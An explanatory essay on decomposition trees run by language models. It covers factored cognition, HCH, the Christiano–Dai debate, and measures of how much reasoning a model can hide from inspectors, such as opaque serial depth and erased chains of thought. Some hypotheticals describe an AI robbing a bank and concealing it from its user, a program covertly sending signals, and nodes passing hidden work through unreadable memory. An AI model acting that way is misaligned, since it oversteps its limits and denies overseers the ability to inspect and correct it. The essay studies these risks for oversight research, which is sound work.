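# Unverified model intuition inside decomposition trees run by language models

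## What a decomposition tree is and what changes when a model does the work

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a question that is too hard to answer all at once. Someone splits the question into smaller subquestions, separate workers answer those or split them again, and the answers combine, level by level, into an answer to the original question. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s because they hoped it would give answers people could trust, even on subjects no single person could master. The workers in their first proposals were human, but most are now language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue and respond to it. Nobody can explain in much detail why such a program gives one answer rather than another.

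*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one sample, the question is "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The model splits it into two questions, asking what year each band started, and answers 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. Given both years, it then picks "Yes".

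Each unit of work in such a tree is a node. The two questions about years are leaves, because a worker answers them without splitting them further. Recomposition is the step that combines the two years into the answer "Yes".

### Splitting, answering, recomposing

The worker at a node can split a question, answer one, or combine the answers from the nodes below. All three jobs look trivial in the sample, which makes it hard to see how different they are.

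The split is easy because neither year depends on the other. In many questions, though, one part depends on the answer to another. To find out whether Paramore's singer is older than The Shins, a worker has to learn who the singer is before looking up a date of birth. Radhakrishnan and colleagues handle this by having the model keep a running list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers of others. The model first answers the ones that refer to nothing, each in a fresh prompt that leaves out the original question and the other subquestions (context isolation). The answers go back to the splitting prompt, where the model substitutes them for the references and drops whatever it no longer needs. This repeats until the model signals that it has enough information. It then receives the original question again, together with every subquestion and answer so far, and makes a final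 choice.

When splitting a question, the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that lacked the context needed to understand it, got no answer, and then wrote nearly the same subquestion again. *DeFT-RAG* (2026), which describes a recent question-answering system of this type, gives a usable definition of a good subquestion. It must identify everything it asks about, either by name or by a description that needs no further lookup, and it must not depend on the answer to any other subquestion. "When did Paramore start?" meets this definition, but "When did the other band start?" doesn't, because it doesn't identify the band.

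Recomposition is a separate skill, so correct subanswers don't guarantee a correct final answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports on two-step questions where a model answered both subquestions correctly and still got the whole question wrong, at rates of up to 18%. The question about the two bands only requires comparing two numbers. Comparing two designs for a city's transit system also requires weighing cost against usefulness and the present against the future, and no list of subanswers contains those weights.

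The jobs in a tree differ, so different models can do them. In *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) splits the question. In one setup, a 7-billion-parameter model then answers the subquestions and a 13-billion-parameter model writes the final answer, on the reasoning that the leaves are simple and the recomposition is not. When a tree uses several models, a reader who wants to know how far to trust the result would have to ask about each one.

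### People who consult copies of themselves

Factored cognition is the idea that difficult thinking might break down into many small, mostly independent tasks. The research nonprofit Ought made it a research project, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. In the thought experiment, this person has 100 assistants, who are copies of the same person with the same fifteen minutes and whose replies arrive instantly. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, so there are 10,000 helpers two layers down and a million three layers down. The question is what such a group could and could not work out.

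The researcher Paul Christiano named the limiting case HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Like the name, the process is recursive, so a person may consult copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, without end. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* defines this more exactly. Let H be a human worker with fifteen minutes, x the task, and n the number of calls to H that the whole process may make. A lone worker produces H(x), while a worker who may delegate produces H(x, H_limit n), where the second term stands for further workers, who may delegate in turn until the n calls run out. HCH is the case where n has no limit. In the paper's worked example, the task is to multiply 351 × 5,019. The worker at the top can ask one worker for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the replies. Those two workers can split their own tasks the same way, until no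 one has to do a hard multiplication.

Nobody can run HCH, of course. Even the finite version multiplies its workers a hundredfold with every layer. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out, is a proposal for getting something like its results at a price one could pay. It works as follows:

1. A person H receives a question and asks several subquestions, one after another. Copies of a model X answer them, and H works out an answer to the question from the replies.
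2. X trains to predict the answers that this team gives.
3. The person teams up with copies of the improved X, and the process repeats.

At the start X answers at random, so it doesn't help the person, and it learns only the simple answers that the person can give alone. Once X can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. The person and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone as X improves. To reduce the person's workload, a second model learns to imitate the person's choices (which subquestions to ask, what to conclude) and generates most of the examples.

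Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training, and they expect that the trained model may solve a problem quite differently from how the person split it. A model that had learned about the two bands this way would answer "Yes" in a single step, without showing any years. A tree that runs afresh for every question, as in the sample, at least leaves its intermediate answers visible.

That visibility was much of the attraction. If an answer is too large for anyone to check, but it came from a thousand steps that a person could each check in a few minutes, then an error, or something worse, would have to appear in a step where somebody could have caught it. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* treats decomposition as necessary for making a language model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise the steps and not just the result.

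Ought's taxonomy already notes a gap in this argument. Even if every worker does their best with what they see and no individual step looks like a mistake, the whole process may still fail because no one sees all of it.

### From human workers to language models

Ought (2020) tested how well isolated people judge small steps, using arguments about film reviews. An expert read a complete review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert picked out quotations that counted against the claim. Other participants then judged single steps of the argument without seeing the rest, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

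Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument and the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. That is a decent result for people who had not read the review, but Ought picked those settings after seeing the data. At two other settings, 40% of the accepted claims were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

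In one failure, the judges accepted a false claim that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, which seemed to support the claim. But the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each step was small enough to fit on a screen, yet judging the steps still took a kind of reading that nobody had managed to break down further. Ought listed overly complex steps as a cause in eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted at one of the settings.

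So the human node was never perfectly transparent. It was also slow, and large trees need more workers than anyone could hire. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, on tasks such as finding where an item ends up after someone applies the same shuffle many times. To get the result of twenty shuffles, the algorithm asks for the result of ten, then asks again from there. They noted that these experiments did not show whether people can split up messy real questions. They also mentioned in passing that a sufficiently sophisticated model might one day take over choosing the subquestions.

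Models took over the answering first. EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, work through nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. With one layer of nesting, it got 66% right, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three layers, it got 17% right, compared with 2%. The tree made GPT-3 much more accurate, though still not reliable, because every step had to be right. Ought's list of its tools shows the same shift. The earlier entries include Patchwork, an app for splitting questions recursively, which Ought designed for multiple users and eventual automation. The entries from September 2022 are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs made up of language model calls. In the sample about the two bands, from a year later, one model does all three jobs and no person takes part.

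By 2026 the workers were agents, models that use tools and work through many steps without human intervention. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of its Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents got past this with a shared record of which smaller statements each statement depended on, so that an agent could see what to prove next. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, calls this a "unified tree", though strictly it is a graph, since several theorems can depend on the same lemma.

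Two months later, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, starting from a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas from the earlier run. One agent had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts to the other 999, as a person would with assistants. This arrangement suits current agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that they cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

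The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it makes no difference why an agent thought of a step or whether it had any reason at all. Most trees have no such check, including those about subjects like the history of rock bands.

### What the two years leave unexplained

The tree for The Shins and Paramore shows that "Yes" rests on 1996 and 2004, and anyone can see that 1996 comes first. It does not show why the model gave those years. The model may have learned something close to an encyclopedia entry in training, or it may have produced a year that merely sounds right for a band of that sort, and the reader gets the same sentence either way. Model intuition is an answer like this, which comes from learned patterns without reasons that someone else could check. A model node is a node whose worker is a language model. A correct answer at the top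 does not show that the leaves are correct, since "Yes" would still have been right if the model had given 2003 for The Shins instead of 1996.

People also rely on unverified intuition. Ought's taxonomy says of the human worker that "her brain is a black box to us", and the judges of the film reviews surely relied on hunches too. Still, a tree of people has some advantages. A person who answers "1996" can often say where the date came from, and the judges in Ought's experiment attached a written explanation to every estimate. A model can also write an explanation, but it may not match what produced the answer, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues concede that they have no access to the ground truth about their model's reasoning. Two people also bring different memories to the same question, whereas if one model fills every node, a second opinion comes from the same source as the first.

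With the tree, the reader has to accept two specific years from the model instead of a bare "Yes". This is arguably an improvement, because the reader can look up a year. But if nobody does, the tree has only moved the reader's trust from one of the model's answers to two others.

Nodes can also differ in size, meaning how much a node may take in, compute and return before its worker has to write the work down for others. One could split the question about The Shins again and ask which sources give a founding date, what date each gives, and which to believe if they differ. This would show more of the work, though each new leaf would still end in something the model just answers. However, Christiano and colleagues grant that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. With no splitting at all, the tree is a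 single node that takes in the entire question, draws on everything the model has learned about both bands, and returns one word.

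## What a pretrained model supplies at each node

Some skills work only on undivided input, so a tree that splits the input loses them. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, used translation as an example when he objected to Christiano's iterated amplification, and the two debated it at length in 2018. They were discussing human workers, or models that learn to imitate them. The objection matters at least as much for pretrained language models, because they have many such skills and can apply them to a whole sentence or document at once.

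### The translator's problem

Someone who learns French and English sees many phrases together with their translations. Christiano writes these as pairs (x, f(x)), where f(x) is the translation of the phrase x. The learner forms a predictive model of f from these pairs and can use it to translate a new x well, but may be unable to inspect the model. A translator will render "je vous en prie" as "you're welcome" in one conversation and "go ahead" in the next, and may have no better explanation than that it sounded right. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a worker can use but cannot put into words or divide into steps.

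Suppose the translator sits at a node of a tree and has to split a sentence between two helpers, who split their halves again. Every helper may know French as well as the translator does, but that knowledge produces a translation only when applied to a whole sentence, and none of the helpers has one. Adding more helpers doesn't fix this. Workers who split 351 × 5,019 all know to add the partial products at the end, but nobody can write down the rule for turning translated fragments into a translated sentence, because the translator's knowledge is tacit.

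Christiano had a reason for wanting small pieces anyway. A worker who reads long inputs might come across something that turns them against the task, such as a clever argument for sabotaging it, and ten copies of the same worker would all fall for the same argument. Short inputs leave less room for that. So he proposed to keep splitting and to accept that the group would lose some abilities. No translator would see the whole sentence, and the translations would get worse. After enough rounds the workers might know no French at all, and might have nothing better to offer than the advice to consult a dictionary. He called such a worker an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. (In his scheme, the overseer is whoever supplies the answers that a model learns from.)

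Christiano thought this might be acceptable as long as the impoverished workers could still learn. If enough of them can find a dictionary, consult human translators and work out how far to rely on each, the group can learn French from them and store what it finds. Relying on outside sources has its own risks, and Christiano granted that this doesn't eliminate the problem, but he hoped it would at least separate it from the problem of training the system.

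A tree can sometimes also recover a skill by using a different method. Christiano tried this with images, using a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the ears with a claim about two lines that meet at a 60-degree angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images by following the same claims upward. Three rounds is not much evidence, and even if he was right, people don't recognise cats that way. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, concluded that with such small inputs, humans have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that instead of learning to reason from humans.

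For translation, Christiano imagined a tree that goes from the source text to a representation of its meaning, and from there to the target text. Dai gave him a test sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still" and adds that a few seconds was their limit. A node goes through each way of splitting the list of words in two. For each split, it passes down questions about what each part might mean, and then about how plausible each pair of meanings is when combined. Nodes further down check whether a phrase is an idiom, or search a large collection of text for similar constructions.

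Dai chose the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It can mean that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that undisciplined children in this class generally couldn't. Christiano conceded that the tree would have to be much deeper to find the second reading, perhaps through a very large search, while a fluent reader only needs to reread the sentence.

Dai also objected that learning linguistics might be harder than learning to translate. Machine learning systems could already learn translation from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, none could learn enough linguistics to translate by applying it. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification, because a tree meant to produce one ability may need other abilities that are harder to train. If linguists were wrong about some concept, every worker who relied on it would also make the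 same mistake.

### Understanding the request

The damage isn't limited to special skills like French, because splitting a task also takes skill. To turn a request into subquestions, a worker has to understand what the person meant, know how such things get done, and keep trying to help that person. Dai called the last of these corrigibility, which in this exchange means roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. He argued that people have tacit knowledge about all of this, so a worker who sees only fragments can't fully apply it.

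Dai expected the impoverished overseer, for example, to take requests too literally without realising it, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous. When he examined how he himself tries to be corrigible, he found that he forms a picture of the user from all the available information and his general sense of people. He then uses that picture to interpret the request and looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and the need to keep the user in charge. He could name these steps but couldn't explain how he carries out most of them.

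Dai saw two difficulties with having the workers learn this from outside too, as Christiano suggested for French. First, workers who contribute only literal-minded steps add little, so one might as well train a model on the outside sources directly. Second, those sources include people, which brings back the earlier dilemma. Learning from people in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted people, but learning in small chunks misses what they know.

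Christiano replied that Dai was counting ordinary mistakes as failures of corrigibility. In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank undetected because it doesn't know the user would find this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence that is probably easy enough to avoid. He said it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the break-in to keep the user from correcting it. He hoped to start from a small core of reasoning that stays corrigible and gets better at understanding its user as the group grows, but he wasn't optimistic about finding a core that already understands its user well.

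This doesn't quite answer Dai, because the kind of failure matters little to a user whose AI has robbed a bank. Christiano did take the objection seriously. He had offered prizes for criticisms of his approach, and in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) he gave $5,000 to Dai's post on learning corrigibility in small pieces and the discussion around it. Dai later listed the AI risk problems he has tried to make clearer in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). He wrote in a comment there that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

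### A worker that takes the sentence whole

A model node avoids the problem because it doesn't split the sentence. It receives the whole French sentence, usually with the surrounding paragraph, and returns the English using what it learned in training. Nobody has to write down how to translate. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, typically most of it in English and a few per cent in other languages, and it learns to translate in the process, although nobody set that as the goal.

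Corrections are just as indirect. Dai asked what a tree should do when a customer sends back a batch of bad translations. If the workers themselves don't change, someone has to find which of an enormous number of nodes went wrong by judging whether each intermediate answer is sensible, which again takes a feeling for the language. Training a neural network on the corrected sentences adjusts parameters throughout the network, so nobody needs to find the faulty part. This makes the skill easier to improve, but nobody learns what was wrong.

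The tree can then split only the work that divides well into parts. To translate a long French contract, one node might list the defined terms and choose an English word for each, and other nodes could each translate a clause using that list. A last node could check that the clauses still refer to each other correctly. A node that sees only one clause may still miss something an earlier clause made clear. But the splits now fall between clauses, so the model can use all its knowledge of French within each one.

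A model node is also less likely to misinterpret requests. A model trained on a lot of text about money, banks and crime will normally take "make me some money" to exclude bank robbery, even if nobody has written a rule about it. Dai's impoverished overseer would have lacked this common sense. However, a model may interpret a request correctly and still not act on that interpretation.

As Dai summarized the dilemma, iterated amplification could be aligned if it broke tasks down enough, or match the best AI systems if it didn't, but could not do both. Most of today's trees don't break tasks down that far. Their nodes read long inputs, so they regain the translator's skill, but Christiano's worry about what a long input might do to a worker applies to them again.

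The other drawback is that the skill comes without reasons. This was also true of the human translator, and Christiano argued for tolerating it. Suppose an AI notices that pressing a certain sequence of buttons correlates with good results, but can't find out why. Pressing them may be its best option. A well-meaning human assistant who noticed the same correlation and understood no more about it would do the same, and would sometimes cause harm. Christiano still considered such an AI aligned.

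The argument assumes that the worker means well and uses everything it can notice. A human assistant usually gives some evidence of both. A model node's unexplained answer might come from something like a translator's feel for French, or from a regularity in the training text that no translator would rely on and that fails in the next sentence. People who reverse-engineer neural networks can't assume that a network represents a problem as a person would. Whether to trust the model's answer therefore depends largely on why people trusted the human worker and whether those reasons also apply to the model.

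### Reasons to trust Bob

In a separate essay, Saunders described three ways to picture the worker in HCH, a setup in which people consult copies of themselves. Each picture offers different reasons to expect the group to be safe.

In the picture Saunders called Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each worker is like a person named Bob. Bob gets a question of reasonable length in ordinary language, thinks for a short time, and sends subquestions to other workers like him. The reasons to trust this arrangement are that Bob means well, he thinks in human concepts, and the workers write to each other in plain language that someone can follow. Saunders considered these reasons incomplete because, as the group grows, it might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, and Bob's good character doesn't rule this out.

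The plain language carries over easily to a model, because model nodes also send each other text that people can read. The human concepts carry over in part, since a model learned its words from people but may not use them for the same reasons people do.

Bob's good intentions are the hard part. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of optimistic plans for AI safety, was most interested in the idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. He didn't know how quickly this guarantee weakens once the imitation is inexact, and thought it depends on the kind of inexactness. There is little to worry about if the copy is the same person, only slightly less intelligent, but if all we know is that people can't tell it from a human, it might do anything that people can't detect. He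 gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as ordered and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect the weaker system's thinking, and to look for situations in which the system was likely to behave badly. A pretrained model is even further from the ideal case because it learned to predict text by a vast number of people rather than to imitate one trustworthy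 person, so its good behaviour needs separate evidence.

The second picture, the Lookup Table, replaces Bob with a table of prewritten entries. A research team led by Alice writes down 100 million queries that supposedly cover all human reasoning. For each query, they list the subquestions to ask and write simple code to combine the answers. Whenever HCH would consult a person, it looks up the entry instead. Trust in the system depends on the team's knowledge and on proofs and tests of the system, rather than on anyone's good intentions at the nodes. One commenter objected that this gives up a main attraction of Christiano's approach, since researchers again have to foresee every important problem of reasoning before they build anything. Saunders partly agreed.

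Hardly any of this applies to a model. If someone ran a model on all 100 million queries and recorded its answers, the result would look like Alice's table. But someone on Alice's team had a reason for each of her entries, while the model's entries would have no known reason until someone checked them.

The third picture, the Overseer's Manual, comes closest to the way people use models today. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions well, Bob studies it, and the team monitors his work. Saunders compares this to translation. A list of German translations for every possible ten-word English sentence would be far too long to write, but a person can be trained to translate any of them on demand. Unlike the table, Bob can also notice a typing error in a question and answer what the sender meant. The team trusts Bob mostly because it has run many experiments with people like him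 and knows what sort of answers the manual leads them to give.

When a node is a model, its prompt serves as the manual. The developer can run the same kind of experiments as Alice, and can run them on the model that will later do the work, as often as they can afford, whereas Alice can only test people like Bob. But no manual covers everything. Bob fills the gaps with common sense that the manual's authors share, so they can guess what he will do in a case they never tried. A model fills them with model intuition, so even if its prompt contains the same sentences as Bob's manual, the developer has much less to go on when predicting how the model will read them in a new situation.

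### Splitting questions the model cannot answer

Researchers can measure how much a model can do with a whole question that it can't do with the parts. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step questions from six datasets. The models had to answer from memory, without search. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. To answer it in steps, a model lists the founding members, gives the capital of each, and picks the northernmost.

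Each model answered every question directly, by answering all the subquestions in one prompt, and by answering each subquestion in a separate prompt, with the same context isolation as in the tree about The Shins. A strong model wrote the splits, in some cases from steps that came with the dataset, and people verified every split. A model that answers every subquestion correctly therefore reaches the correct final answer, and bad splitting can't explain a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the datasets.

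| Model and dataset | Whole question | Subquestions in one prompt | One subquestion per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 45.5 | 72.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 24.5 | 34.1 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bamboogle | 85.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 47.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

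Splitting often helped the weaker models a great deal. The splits contain no new facts, so Llama must already have had much of what it needed for Bamboogle and failed to combine it without help. Some of the gain in the middle column may come from that prompt's worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked. The three strongest models, which also include Gemini 2.5 Flash, had little room to improve. They did slightly better on some datasets and slightly worse on others when all the subquestions were in one prompt. With one subquestion per prompt, they did worse than with the whole question in 16 of 18 model-dataset combinations, and by 3.4 percentage points on average across all 18.

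Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalised the steps that a split spells out. That seems plausible, especially because GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched on, so it could have split the "whole" question itself in a chain of thought before answering. All three models were at the frontier in late 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. If the explanation is right, newer models should gain even less from splits made by someone else.

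If a model doesn't know a fact, asking for it separately won't produce it, but splitting the question can show that the fact is missing. Madhwal and colleagues compare the direct answer with the answer from the split, and have the system say "I don't know" where the two differ. The idea is that a model tends to give a fact it knows in the same form each time, while an invented answer is likely to change. They tested this method against asking the model whether it was sure. On Bamboogle, asking caught 37% of Llama's wrong answers and comparing answers caught 90%. For the three models they report on in detail, comparing answers also did better in 17 of 18 cases on a score that combines how many errors a method catches with how many of its alarms are right.

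Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what the right answer is. When the strongest models' direct answers disagreed with the ones from the split, both were wrong 67% of the time. In most of these cases, switching to the answer from the split would not have helped, and "I don't know" was the best available answer. When the model answers all the subquestions in one prompt, the comparison takes 5.6 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as answering directly.

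This method also depends on the model being inconsistent when it's wrong. On CRAG, another dataset, GPT-5.1 sometimes gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better, with a combined score of 0.66 against 0.53. Using both methods and abstaining if either flagged the answer worked best, with a score of 0.75. Another problem is that nobody verifies a tree's splits outside the laboratory, though the study found that a 70-billion-parameter model could write usable splits in most of the cases that people checked.

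Sometimes a model answered the whole question correctly but failed on the steps. In one such case, it couldn't produce the intermediate facts from which the answer follows. Madhwal and colleagues suspect a shortcut, where the model gets from the question to the answer through some association without having the facts in between. But the result would look much the same if the model had real knowledge that it could use on the whole question but not on the pieces, and the right answer alone doesn't show which of the two happened. In the second case, a tree made up only of questions about the pieces couldn't draw on all of the model's knowledge.

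## How much reasoning one node can hide

A model that answers a question correctly but fails on the steps may have done those steps where nobody can read them. How much unseen work a node can do depends on how it produces its answer.

The simplest node answers at once. It receives "When did The Shins start?" and returns "1996", so an inspector sees only a question and an answer. Someone with access to the model's internals can look further, but this is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for following how a Claude model gets from the words it reads to the words it writes. For a prompt of a few dozen words, people needed a few hours to understand the results, which captured only a fraction of the computation. At that rate, inspecting a tree of a thousand such nodes would take more than a year of full-time work.

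Other nodes write a chain of thought before they answer. An inspector can read it, provided that the model or the company running it lets them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on requests meant to draw out their reasoning. GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share the reasoning on 99 of 100 items, while none of the other models did this. (The researchers defined this kind of refusal by reading GPT-5's own responses, which partly explains such an extreme figure.)

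A node can also be an agent that searches, runs programs, abandons one approach for another and returns a paragraph. For a sense of scale, solutions to the 2,500 expert-written problems in the *LongCoT* benchmark run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The log may contain all of the agent's work, but the node above it in the tree receives only the paragraph.

### Measuring the longest unreadable computation

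Most language models are transformers. A transformer produces each token in a forward pass, which sends the input through a fixed stack of layers. During the pass, information can move up to the next layer or across to later tokens. It can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through the output token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must therefore come out as text at some point.

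Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a network can do without a readable step in between. They base it on circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what a layer is, since some operations might count as separate layers or as part of an existing one. Layers also differ in how much work they do in sequence. An attention layer, which compares tokens with each other, does more than a plain multiplication.

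A circuit is a network of gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or taking the larger. A gate may also apply a function to a single number, as long as the function is smooth or made up of smooth pieces. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

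Depth(f) = min over circuits C of size poly(S) of (longest path in C)

Here f is the function the network computes, S is the network's number of parameters, and poly(S) means that the circuit's size may grow no faster than some fixed power of S. Without this limit, the circuit could be a table listing the right output for every possible input, and a network that reasons at length might count as shallow.

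People can read a computation at certain points, which in an ordinary transformer are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between a readable point and the readable points that feed into it, which for a transformer is the depth of one forward pass. A longer chain of thought doesn't increase it, because every token in the chain is readable.

Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the network as its developers built it and count operations, with those that can happen side by side counting once. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Their small worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

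- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a function, which makes 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a function, which makes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which makes 3.

The bound for the whole network is 9. A bound was also worked out by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At maximum text length |
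|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model. Model size matters more, but the largest model has only 2.6 times the depth of the smallest, despite having about 27 times as many parameters. A step is something like adding two numbers, and summing 4,096 numbers takes twelve steps even when the additions run in parallel, so 11,662 steps amount to far fewer than 11,662 thoughts. The true depth could also be far below the bound.

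Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the counting in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 28 layers and 91 billion parameters, and uses about 11 billion of them for each token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. Text length explains little of this gap. They calculated the mixture-of-experts figure for a much shorter text, of 512 tokens, but by the formula in the table, shortening Gemma's text to that length would reduce its depth by only 128 steps.

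This is probably because experts run in parallel, so adding more makes a model wider but not deeper. The comparison is between two upper bounds for a single design, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude only that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth than ordinary ones. If they're right, a mixture-of-experts model would suit a leaf, because it can store a lot of knowledge but has less room for a long hidden argument.

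Other designs leave more room for hidden reasoning. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and T_cot the length of the chain of thought. O(…) gives the rate of growth without constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token | O((L + T) log D) |
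| Transformer that feeds its internal state back in place of written tokens | O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no bound in these terms |

The memory in the last row would be a particular problem for a tree if the nodes shared it, because one node could leave half-finished work there for another, and an inspector who read every message between them would miss it. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish enough about their designs for outsiders to do this calculation, so the Gemma figures may not be typical of the models used in most trees today.

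The number also depends on a judgement about which points are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and whether training pushed the text towards ordinary human writing. They acknowledge that there is no clean definition, and that even a readable token is only a snapshot of the computation.

### Erasing the chain

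Opaque serial depth measures how much sequential work fits into a forward pass, but it doesn't identify which tasks need more. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. The paper treats a forward pass as a shallow circuit, meaning one whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The gates in these circuits can read any number of inputs at once, so their depths aren't comparable with the Gemma figures.

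In the main example, an object can be in any of 60 orientations, and the model reads a list of rotations and has to give the final orientation. This is easy for anyone who writes down the orientation after each rotation. But once the list is long enough, a shallow circuit's best possible accuracy falls to one in 60, the same as guessing.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about such tasks. All three use the observation that a procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is itself a shallow circuit, so the limit on shallow circuits applies to it too.

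The Necessity theorem covers the case where a model writes its chain as usual and someone then replaces it with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots. Producing and reading the dots takes only a constant number of steps, so accuracy drops to the ceiling or below. Training can't change this, because the theorem limits what any transformer of fixed depth can compute when it answers.

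The Depth theorem asks whether something shallow could have written the chain. Let η be the average distance between the model's own chains and those of a shallow imitator, where 0 means they are statistically identical and 1 means they never coincide. Then

accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ η

A model that always gets the rotations right has an accuracy of 1, while the ceiling is about 1/60, so η must be at least about 59/60. No shallow process can write chains that closely resemble this model's. The steps have to build on each other, in a sequence that grows with the list of rotations.

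The Locality theorem implies that the model does all of its long sequential work before the chain ends. The model then needs only one forward pass to produce the answer, so a shallow circuit could compute the answer from the question and the chain.

To test this, He and colleagues trained small transformers on the rotations. The models were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations when they had their chains, but scored only 1.5% to 1.9% when the chains were erased, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained to write only every second or every fourth orientation also did no better than guessing. Models that learned to answer without a chain could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

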